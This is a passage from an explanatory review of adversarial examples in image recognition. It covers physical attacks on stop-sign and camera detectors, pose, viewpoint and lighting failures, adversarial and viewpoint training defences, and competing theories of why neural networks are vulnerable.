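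How often hiding and faking would work depends heavily on the number of moments. At 25 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in about 2.7 seconds, so 20 moments would require it to store a sign in about 0.13 seconds. The tests showed only that one second is enough. One moment per second would give about three, and hiding would then work 73 per cent of the time and faking 27 per cent.

The moments aren't really independent either. A pattern that works from 20 metres will probably work from 19.5 metres too, so successes tend to come together. If all 20 moments always had the same outcome, memory would make no difference, and the chances would remain 90 and 10 per cent. The true odds probably lie between these extremes.

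Wang and colleagues use a version of the formula in which success varies with distance. They photographed printed white-box attacks outdoors and ran research detectors on the photos. They then calculated the chance that an attack would hide a stop sign throughout a vehicle's approach, averaged over three driving speeds and a range of times needed to store a sign.

| Attack | Average success per picture | Success in the worst 5-metre stretch | Calculated success over the whole approach |
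|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 (the sticker attack) | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

The sticker attack succeeded in every picture taken from 25 to 30 metres, but in only one in ten from 5 to 10 metres, where the car would have another chance to store the sign. An attack that hides signs can therefore fail if it stops working anywhere along the car's path, while one that fakes signs may only need to work in a small area that the car drives through. For SIB, hiding looked about three times as effective as faking when the researchers averaged over pictures, but the calculated success over the whole approach was 45.1 per cent for hiding and 87.6 per cent for faking.

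These are calculations, and the researchers did not test fake signs on the four cars. Memory also cannot explain all the failed attacks on the roof, because the car without memory resisted every attack and both successful attacks hid a sign from a car with memory. Many of the attacks may have transferred badly to the cars' networks.

### Reports from 2026

In August 2026, at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a brightly patterned vinyl wrap past a roadside camera made by Flock. Flock's systems read number plates and also identify vehicles by make, colour and other features. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell*, Swearingen said the camera recorded the car but did not classify it as a car, and that he had run about 31 million tests beforehand.

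A person would still recognise the Yaris as a car, so this fits the definition of an adversarial example. But it was a single public test, so it covers only one set of conditions. To find the range of conditions in which the wrap works, testers would need to drive the car past the camera at other distances, angles and times of day. They would also need to drive it past without the wrap to measure how often the camera misses it anyway. The car was still visible in the footage, so someone watching the recording could find it.

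In a more thorough study, *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) found that repeating patterns could control the distance that stereo cameras estimated to real obstacles. These cameras estimate distance by matching points between two pictures taken side by side, because nearby objects shift more between the pictures than distant ones. Regular stripes look alike, so the software may match the wrong pair and misjudge the distance. With one commercial camera, the ZED2, an obstacle could appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than it was.

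They found similar weaknesses in two conventional matching algorithms, three deep-learning models and a system that combined stereo cameras with lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In simulation, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

The attack needs no gradient and also works on software that uses no machine learning, so opaque weights cannot be the whole cause. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute it to how stereo cameras sample and calibrate images. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the team changed the depth software to recognise repeated patterns rather than only training it on more examples. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, warned that ordinary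 repeating patterns, such as the stripes of a fence, can cause the error without an attacker.

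## Errors caused by pose and lighting alone

Image classifiers can misclassify an ordinary object when only the camera's position, the object's pose or the lighting differs from a picture they get right. For example, a network may fail to recognise a school bus lying on its roof. If someone searches for such a view, and a person would still recognise the object, the picture fits the definition of an adversarial example, although most pixels change by far more than 8/255. If the view comes about by chance, the error is an ordinary mistake, but the consequences for a self-driving car are the same.

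A defender's options depend on whether the training pictures covered the conditions that cause the error. People rarely photograph upside-down buses, so a network may fail on them for lack of examples, which the defender could add. If the network fails in conditions that training covered well, the defender has no obvious gap to fill.

### Familiar objects in strange poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects against a plain background. When the objects stood upright at ordinary distances, the Inception-v3 network classified 83 per cent of the pictures correctly. When they were placed in random positions and orientations, its median accuracy per object was 3.09 per cent. The researchers also started from poses that the network classified correctly and changed one thing at a time. The smallest change that caused an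 error was typically a turn of 8 to 10°, a sideways shift of two pixels, or a 5.4 per cent change in apparent size.

The 3 per cent figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many random positions put the object far from the camera, and the correct answers clustered among the nearer ones. People might also fail to recognize the objects in some of these pictures. For *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and in odd poses, and asked people and networks to choose between two names for each image. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9 per cent of the odd poses, while five vision networks averaged 67.1 per cent, where guessing would score 50. The researchers had picked nearly half of the odd poses because another network failed on them, which biases the comparison against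 networks. But on the rest, people were still almost perfect and the best of the five networks scored 82 per cent. People who saw each odd pose for only 40 milliseconds scored 69.8 per cent, so they seem to need time to recognize objects in odd poses.

Alcorn and colleagues found that lighting had little effect. Switching between bright, medium and dark scenes changed the accuracy for a typical object by at most 2.29 percentage points. This is weak evidence that lighting matters little, because the network was already wrong 97 per cent of the time and its accuracy could not fall much further. Their figures for how often errors transfer between networks have a similar problem. AlexNet misclassified 99.9 per cent of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, but it also misclassified 99.67 per cent of random poses. Better evidence of transfer comes from a third network, ResNet-50. In 27.7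 per cent of its errors, it gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3, out of 1,000 possible labels.

### Small turns and shifts

Much milder changes also cause errors. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated flat pictures by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. Three numbers describe each change, so the researchers could test every picture with all 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts.

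| Share still correct | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random setting | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random settings | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of all 775 settings | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On the colour pictures, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as one random try. The angles that fool a network are scattered, so it may fail at one angle, work correctly a few degrees further on, and then fail again. The gradient only gives the direction in which the error rises from the current angle, so the search gets stuck on a small peak in the error. An attacker who changes pixels can move in thousands of directions and rarely gets stuck this way.

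Rotating an image causes errors even when its corners stay in the frame. When the researchers added a black border so that nothing was cut off, accuracy at the worst setting was still only 6.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 per cent on ImageNet. Training against pixel changes did not help much on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was still only 6.0 per cent, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy from 26.0 to 1.2 per cent.

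The obvious fix is data augmentation, which here means training on pictures randomly rotated and shifted within the same range as in the test. On CIFAR-10, the retrained network classified 90.9 per cent of pictures correctly at a random setting, but only 58.9 per cent at the worst of the 775 settings. On ImageNet, the figures were 68.6 and 32.9 per cent. Augmentation repaired the typical case, but it barely improved worst-case accuracy on ImageNet.

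### Errors inside the training range

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) ran a stricter test of conditions covered in training. They rendered about half a million training pictures of objects from 11 categories, 1,000 of each object. Each picture had one to four lights. Ten numbers set the camera's position, aim, tilt and field of view, and another 11 set each light's position, aim, size and colour. The researchers drew all these values at random from fixed ranges, with no preference for upright objects or good light. They used the same ranges for the test pictures.

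Their method for finding errors, CMA-Search, needs no gradient. It starts from the camera settings of a picture that the network classifies correctly and works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random settings close to the current ones, render each, and run the network on the pictures.
2. If the network gets any of them wrong, and the settings lie inside the training range, stop.
3. Otherwise, pick out the settings that gave the correct label the lowest probability.
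4. Move the centre of the next batch towards those settings, and stretch the batch in the directions where they lay. If raising the camera while moving it left worked best, the next batch spreads further along that line.
5. Repeat, for up to 15 rounds.

The same procedure also works when it changes the lights and keeps the camera fixed. The table gives the share of correctly classified pictures for which the procedure found an error, and the average size of the change as a share of the available range.

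| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Error found by moving camera | Camera change | Error found by changing light | Light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |

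Training on a wide and even range of poses did not remove Alcorn's failures, which suggests that missing poses were not the only cause. The remaining errors showed no clear pattern. They did not occur mainly on upside-down objects or at extreme angles, so a defender could not tell from them which kind of picture to add.

The image results alone, however, don't show that a network with 99 per cent accuracy would have errors so close to its correct answers. The networks tested were poor to begin with. ResNet18 got a quarter of ordinary test pictures wrong, so errors were likely to be close, and the search succeeded less often on the more accurate networks. The objects also had a single plain material in place of their real surfaces, which may have made some views hard for people too.

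In a simpler experiment, Madan and colleagues trained networks to separate two classes of points, each point a list of 20, 100 or 500 numbers. In one class every number lay between −10 and 10, and in the other between 20 and 40, so any one number was enough to tell the classes apart. The networks classified over 99 per cent of new points correctly, yet CMA-Search found an error inside the training range near almost every point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 numbers to 100 raised the required number of training examples almost a hundredfold, and with 500 numbers even 10 million examples were not enough. Retraining one network on the same data from different random starting weights raised the search's success rate from 14 to 99 per cent.

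"Coverage" can therefore mean that training includes every kind of condition, or that it includes an example close to every condition that can occur. Madan's networks had the first kind of coverage. A thousand pictures of an object are spread very thinly over 21 or more camera and light settings, and the experiment with points suggests that the number of examples needed for the second kind grows steeply with the number of settings.

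### Why a grid of conditions misses these errors

Testing a network on a regular grid of conditions treats every region equally, but the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Engstrom and colleagues could use a grid because they varied only three parameters. An object's pose in space has six, three for position and three for rotation. Ten settings for each make a million renderings per object, which take nearly three hours at 100 renderings a second.

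It is also a coarse test. Ten settings around a full circle are 36° apart, while Alcorn and colleagues found errors after turns of 8 to 10°. Suppose that the network fails in one small pocket of conditions, which covers 5 per cent of the range of each parameter. The grid points are 10 per cent apart, so for any one parameter the chance that a grid value falls within the pocket is one half. A grid point lies inside the pocket only if this happens for all six, and the chance of that is

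(1/2)⁶ = 1/64.

After a million renderings, the defender would still miss the pocket about 98% of the time. Fifty settings per parameter would catch it but require 15.6 billion renderings, or about five years at the same speed. Lighting adds more parameters. The simplest scenes used by Madan and colleagues, with a single lamp, have 21 parameters, so testing ten settings for each would require 10²¹ renderings.

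If a network has many such pockets, the grid will hit some of them and give a fair estimate of the average error rate. But it can't show that the space between two correctly classified grid points is free of errors. CMA-Search covers that space better because it uses each result to choose where to search next.

### Training on the worst viewpoints

A defender can apply the same idea to training by looking for views that currently cause errors and training on those, instead of adding random views. Engstrom and colleagues tried a simple version that draws ten random rotations and shifts of each training picture and trains only on the one with the highest error. Training took about six times as long. Accuracy at the worst grid setting was 69.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, up from 58.9 per cent with ordinary augmentation, and 52.8 per cent on ImageNet, up from 32.9 per cent. Widening the training range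 and taking a majority vote over several randomly rotated copies of each test picture raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 82 per cent.

Pose errors are harder to fix for solid objects, because rotating a flat picture cannot show a new side of the object. Alcorn and colleagues retrained AlexNet on its original photographs plus renderings of their 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. Its error on new poses of those objects fell from 99.67 to 6.7 per cent, but the network had mostly learned those particular objects, and its error on seven others from the same classes was still 89.2 per cent.

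ViewFool, an attack from 2022, starts with pictures of an object from many sides and builds a model that can draw it from any direction. It then looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints, since a single one might owe its effect to a flaw in the drawing. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, extended it to several regions per object and used it for training. They look for the weights W that solve

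min over W of Σ over objects of max over p of { E over v ~ p of [ L(f(R(v)), y) ] + λ · H(p) }.

Here v is a viewpoint, R(v) is the image from that viewpoint, and L is the loss of the network f when the correct label is y. The inner search finds p, a distribution over viewpoints with a high average loss. H(p) measures how varied the viewpoints are, and λ sets how much that variety counts. The outer step adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on those viewpoints.

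Finding adversarial viewpoints reliably required a good search. Against ResNet-50, viewpoints found by random search had an attack success rate of 64.12 per cent, and those found by ViewFool had a rate of 91.50 per cent. Against Swin-B, a stronger network, the rates were 19.88 and 73.85 per cent, so a defender who relied on random views would have thought Swin-B fairly safe.

The researchers trained on nine objects from each of 100 classes and tested on a tenth object from each. The table shows accuracy at the worst viewpoints that the extended attack found.

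| Views added to training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Common viewpoints | 19.3% | 46.5% |
| Random viewpoints | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Worst viewpoints, ViewFool | 58.8% | 82.0% |
| Worst viewpoints, extended attack | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. The gains carried over to new objects, unlike those from Alcorn's retraining, perhaps because the network was trained on nine examples of each class. But they were much smaller on real photographs such as those in ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and where ResNet-50's accuracy rose only from 35.9 to 37.4 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore seems limited to rendered pictures like those used in training.

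*Omniview-Tuning* (2024) applied viewpoint training to versions of CLIP. Accuracy on a set of difficult rendered views rose by 16.6 to 22.4 percentage points, reaching 69.8 per cent for the largest version. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures also rose slightly.

### Large models in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, the best models had overcome some of the older weakness. On the odd poses that Ollikka and colleagues used, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent, almost as high as people, while GPT-4o scored 84.8 per cent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 62.5 per cent. All three models are now long out of date. The test used a fixed set of 96 pictures, though, and nobody had searched for poses that Gemini in particular got wrong. Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, did search for misleading 3D changes, starting from single photographs. They found changes that fooled various vision-language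 models and reproduced them with real objects.

Smaller models still do worse as distance increases. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered a person outdoors from different sides and at different times of day, and asked models with up to 8 billion parameters whether anyone was visible. The larger models in this group averaged 84.7 per cent at 5.4 metres and 71.8 per cent at 23 metres, while the YOLO11x detector fell from 73.9 to 50.3 per cent. High scores on this test can be misleading. One model reached 94.7 per cent at the closest range, but on a measure that weights both answers equally, it scored about the same as if it had always answered "yes".

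Moving the camera can make a robot fail at tasks it otherwise completes. *LIBERO-Plus*, a 2025 robot benchmark, moves the camera up to twice as far from the scene, shifts it around the scene and turns it. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) reports that success rates fell from over 90 per cent to below 30 per cent under such changes, and attributes the fall to overfitting to the camera positions used in training.

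Newer networks do better overall under varied lighting but still lose accuracy in the dark. *LCLA* (2026) compared image networks inside a navigation system in an unfamiliar room. With CLIP, the system reached its goal in 53.8 per cent of trials in very low light and 63.9 per cent at CLIP's best light level. With the newer SigLIP2, the figures were 70.9 and 84.8 per cent. SigLIP2 did better in very low light than CLIP did at any light level, but its success rate fell more between its best and worst conditions, by 14 percentage points compared with 10 for CLIP.

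A network that is robust to changes in lighting may not be robust to changes in viewpoint. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), DINOv3 was the best network at matching the parts of an object across views, and SigLIP2 was among the weakest. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports that DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, scored 0.762 at marking out objects in upright pictures but 0.456 when the pictures were rotated by 90°.

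Detecting that an object has rotated also seems to be easier for models than judging how far. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested 12 vision-language models on pairs of pictures. The models detected rotation 87.8 per cent of the time, but chose the correct rough range for the angle only 40.5 per cent of the time. Guessing the range would score 33.3 per cent, and people scored 88.9 per cent.

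## Competing explanations of the underlying weakness

The defender knows many inputs on which her network fails, but the right repair depends on why it fails. If the network has fitted coincidences in its training pictures, more data or a penalty on complicated solutions may help. If it relies on faint patterns that do distinguish cats from dogs, more photographs will contain the same patterns, so she has to stop the network from using them. It is also possible that, because of the geometry of image space, almost every picture is close to one the network gets wrong, in which case no training will remove all the errors.

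Gorton and Lewis attribute the weakness to superposition, one of several candidate explanations. Most of the others concern the function that a network computes rather than how its units store features.

### Too much linearity

Ian Goodfellow and two colleagues gave the first detailed explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that deep networks behave almost like simple weighted sums, so thousands of tiny input changes that push the output in the same direction add up, as in the toy cat-and-dog classifier. Their main evidence was that the best possible attack on a weighted sum, a single step along the gradient's sign, also fools deep networks. If they are right, retraining the same kind of network on more pictures should help little, because the network stays about as linear.

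Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the score an attack has to overcome can also grow with the number of pixels. They trained two linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, one on 28 × 28 pictures and the other on the same digits enlarged to 200 × 200. Both had an error rate of 2.7 per cent, and making them misclassify 99 per cent of the test digits took almost the same average change per pixel. The toy classifier was so vulnerable because the signs of its weights were unrelated to the picture, which kept the clean score small.

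They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every picture is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 pictures of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by lightening the black half past mid-grey, which a person would also notice.

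Linearity is therefore not enough to cause the weakness. It also doesn't explain why attacks with many small steps beat single-step attacks on deep networks, since one step would work just as well on a linear function.

### A tilted boundary

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that photographs vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The boundary between two classes can tilt along one of the low-variation directions without changing how any of the photographs are classified.

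Suppose a picture consists of only two numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second always lies between −0.01 and 0.01. If a classifier answers "cat" whenever the first number is positive, an attacker must change that number by more than 1 to fool it. Another classifier adds 20 times the second number to the first and answers "cat" if the total is positive. It also gets every unaltered picture right, because the extra term never exceeds 0.2 in size. But an attacker can make it answer "dog" for any cat by lowering the second number by slightly more than 0.06.

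Tanay and Griffin regard the strongest adversarial examples as a symptom of overfitting, because a network might tilt its decision boundary to fit a few oddities in its training images. They predict that regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, will remove these examples, as it did in their tests on linear classifiers.

Overfitting can make a deep network vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a ResNet18 to separate all-black pictures from all-white ones, with slight noise in every pixel and the wrong label on 10 per cent of the pictures. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. The ResNet18, trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test picture after a change of 0.01 per pixel. When training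 stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

A 2019 experiment found that adversarial perturbations contain information useful for classifying new photographs, which they would not if they only exploited chance patterns in one training set.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks pick up faint patterns that people ignore but that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

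E[ y · f(x) ] > 0,

which means that on average it points to the right label. It is robust if this remains true when an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation δ for each picture:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well.

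To test whether such features exist, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 in the usual way.
2. For each training picture they chose a target class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that birds became "cat" and cats became "deer".
3. They altered the picture with 100 small gradient steps until the network gave it the target label. The total change was equivalent to about two brightness steps per value.
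4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class, so that to a person it looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on untouched test pictures with the correct labels.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, nine broad classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
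| Altered, next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. Every picture that looked like a cat had the label "deer", so a network that learned only from what people can see would call real cats "deer" and score close to zero. This network got 43.7 per cent right, where guessing would get 10 per cent, so the perturbations must have contained something that also helps to classify ordinary photographs.

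In a companion experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from the training set. They rebuilt each training picture to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network responded to. They then trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures without any attacks. Under an attack that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 4.5 per cent, the new network classified 48.2 per cent of test pictures correctly. At twice the perturbation limit, its accuracy was 21.9 per cent, compared with 70.9 per cent for the adversarially trained network. The data therefore accounts for part of the weakness, though the rebuilt pictures did not transfer all of the robustness.

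This explanation also accounts for transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar non-robust features, so a perturbation that changes those features can fool them all. The researchers found that the network designs that learned best from the altered pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* objected that the new network might simply have copied the old one through its answers. Ilyas and colleagues replied that the experiment also works when the two networks have different designs, and that their theory predicts the new network will copy useful features. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), researchers who were sceptical at first later replicated and extended the results.

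Nakkiran raises a more serious objection with an attack that fools one network while ten others, trained the same way from different starting weights, still give the correct label. Both attacks in the table had a perturbation limit of 8/255, and the last column gives the results of repeating the experiment with the next class in the list as the target.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on the altered pictures |
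|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the original network almost every time, but a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing about real photographs. Some adversarial examples are therefore specific to one network. Ilyas and colleagues accepted this and replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. If some do, fixing the others will not solve the problem.

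*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes, as a refinement, that the faint patterns are usually entangled with larger ones that people can recognise. This would explain the paper's finding that attacks built on robust networks transfer better than those built on ordinary networks.

If non-robust features are the main cause, ordinary retraining on more photographs won't help, because the new photographs contain the same patterns. The defender has to penalise the network for using these patterns, as adversarial training does, and should expect to lose some accuracy because they carry useful information.

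### Dimples in the boundary

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, interpret the same experiment differently. They start from the common observation that natural pictures occupy only a thin sheet, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. The manifold is like a sheet of paper floating level in the middle of a room, with every natural photograph somewhere on it. Shamir and colleagues claim that training makes the boundary between cats and other things a second sheet that lies almost flat against the paper, dipping just below each cat and rising just above everything else. One might have expected a vertical wall that cuts the paper into regions. The network labels whatever lies above the second sheet "cat".

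Such a boundary is easy to learn, because shallow dimples can separate cats from dogs even where the two are well mixed on the paper. But every photograph ends up very close to it. An attacker only has to move a cat slightly downwards, off the paper, instead of across it to the nearest dog. This would explain why perturbations look like noise and not like parts of the target animal.

The table applies the model to the experiment with mislabelled pictures. Heights are measured from the paper, in units of the distance from a photograph to the boundary.

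| Original picture | Boundary of the first network | Height after the attack | New label | Boundary of the second network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, at height 0 | −1 | −2 | "deer" | −1 |
| Bird, at height 0 | 1 | 2 | "cat" | 1 |

The second network has to put its boundary above the altered cats, which now count as deer, and below the altered birds, which now count as cats, so it ends up with nearly the same boundary as before. An unaltered cat at height 0 lies above that boundary, so the network labels it "cat", although it was never trained on a cat with that label. On this reading, the perturbations need not contain any pattern typical of real cats.

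To test the model, the researchers approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, which compresses pictures and rebuilds them. On CIFAR-10, attacks that had to stay on the sheet needed an average distance of 1.87, while attacks that had to leave it needed only 0.305. The sheet's low dimension could account for most of this gap. It had about 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so almost any direction in that space points mostly away from it. Even if networks were no more sensitive to changes off the sheet than along it, an attack that stayed on the sheet would need roughly five times the distance of one that left it, and the measured factor was about six.

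A more direct measurement has the same problem. The researchers divided the length of each perturbation by the length of the part that lay along the sheet. The ratio was 5.59 on CIFAR-10, 5.5 on ImageNet and 3.68 on MNIST, while random directions would give about 4.9, 6.5 and 7. Only artificial data, for which they knew exactly where the sheet was, gave clear support. With two curved sheets, the ratios were 18 and 33, compared with about 4.9 for random directions.

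The model also doesn't explain some errors. Madan and colleagues found errors by moving only the camera or the lights within the training range, so the images that caused errors were of the same kind as the training images. Shamir and colleagues call the transfer of adversarial examples between different networks the main remaining mystery.

If this explanation is right, more ordinary photographs will help little, because they all lie on the sheet and give the network no information about what is above or below it. Adversarial training adds correctly labelled pictures slightly off the sheet, which forces the network to make deeper dimples. This makes training harder and may reduce accuracy. The researchers would prefer to move each picture back onto the sheet before classifying it, but nobody knows precisely where the sheet is. Diffusion purification attempts something similar, and adaptive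 attacks have largely defeated it.

### Errors that geometry makes unavoidable

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) asked whether any classifier could avoid adversarial examples. Their proofs use an odd property of high-dimensional spaces. If you take half the surface of an ordinary ball of radius 1 and add every point within 0.1 of that half, about 45 per cent of the surface is left. Doing the same on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than one part in seven million.

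This matters because a single label, such as "cat", usually covers less than half of the space. The other labels then cover at least half, so almost every point labelled "cat" is close to a point with another label, whatever the shape of the boundary. For pictures with values between 0 and 1, Shafahi and colleagues prove that a random cat picture is either misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with a probability of at least

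1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is the highest concentration of cat pictures anywhere in the space, where 1 means that they are spread perfectly evenly. The proof assumes that

- U is finite, so the cat pictures do not all lie on an infinitely thin sheet;
- the classifier gives a label to every possible picture, including pure noise;
- it labels at most half of all possible pictures "cat".

The formula's guarantee depends on U. If cat pictures were spread evenly, it would guarantee an error within a distance of 1 for 99.97 per cent of them. For a CIFAR-10 picture, that is a change of under five brightness steps per value. If cat pictures instead occupied only the middle half of each value's range, which would still include a great deal of meaningless noise, U would be 2³⁰⁷² and the formula would guarantee nothing until the change reached about 85 steps per value. Real cat pictures are far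 more concentrated than that.

The theorem applies to any classifier, including a person. People still recognize a cat after a change of five steps, so natural pictures can't meet the theorem's conditions for guaranteeing adversarial examples at such small distances. The formula is also weak for limits on each pixel value. At 8/255 it guarantees nothing even when U is 1, and a tighter version helps only if the class covers a very small part of the space.

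Shafahi and colleagues discuss several ways around the result. For example, a classifier could answer "don't know" for most of the space, but an attacker could then push pictures into that region. They also show that having many dimensions does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. Replacing every pixel of an MNIST digit with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions, but the distance needed to fool every possible classifier and the picture's length as a vector both double, so their ratio stays the same. CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool than networks trained on enlarged digits with almost the same number of dimensions, probably because photographs are more varied. They call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

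*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses similar geometry to prove that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples. These networks have learned nothing, so their adversarial examples can't come from predictive features. But the proof does not cover trained networks, so it doesn't show what training could achieve, which is what a defender wants to know.

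If a class met the theorem's conditions, no retraining could raise robustness above the limit. Nobody knows the limit for real photographs, so the theorem is not a reason to stop working on defenses.

### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) also attributes the weakness to high dimension, but to the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a class. The paper defines a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible pictures to which the network gives a "cat" probability above 0.9. If this region extends in nearly every direction, any picture is likely to be close to it.

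To sample the region, they start from a picture of pure random noise and follow the gradient that raises the "cat" probability, keeping every value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times. They then measure the variance λ of the samples along each of their main directions and calculate the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ².

If the samples vary equally in 100 directions, d is 100, but if the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in the other 99, d is only 3.9. A second method compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. It gives only a lower bound here, because a million samples are far too few to fill a space with so many dimensions.

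| Measured on CIFAR-10 | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural pictures of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network, 0% robust accuracy | about 3,060 of 3,072 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | about 150 |

On ImageNet, a standard network's region for a class filled over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, while natural pictures fill about 20. CLIP's regions were similarly large, and its region for a string of random letters was about as large as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

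A toy model connects dimension with distance. The region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, with d dimensions in a space of D. The expected squared distance from a random point is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a region of few dimensions to about 50 for one that extends in all of them. The model shows the direction of the effect but not its full size. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only 3, so an attacker who had to cover 50 would fail.

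The researchers then examined 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. More robust networks had regions of lower dimension that lay further from random noise. The squared distance was close to zero in the least robust networks and about 600 in those whose regions had the lowest dimension. Most samples looked like noise to a person, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable. In a network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the recognisable deer, dogs and horses came from regions with 80, 133 and 140 dimensions.

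These results don't show that lower dimension causes robustness. Nobody had trained the networks to have low-dimensional regions. Adversarial training moves the boundaries away from the training pictures, and it could lower the dimension as a side effect. Dimension and robustness are also only loosely related, since one network reached 43 per cent robust accuracy even though its regions had between 1,397 and 3,016 dimensions. Using a threshold of 0.9 might itself lower the dimension measured for robust networks. These networks typically give correctly classified test pictures a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent, while standard networks often give 95 per cent or more, so the threshold selects much more extreme pictures from robust networks.

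The sampling method probably affects the estimate too. A million pictures of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. In a standard network, the search hardly has to move before the probability passes 0.9, so the samples are still almost pure noise and a figure of 3,060 is to be expected. In a robust network, the search has to go much further, which can draw the samples together. Low dimension and long distance may therefore be signs of the same thing rather than separate confirmations of the theory. The researchers also sometimes had to add noise or momentum to the search for the more robust networks.

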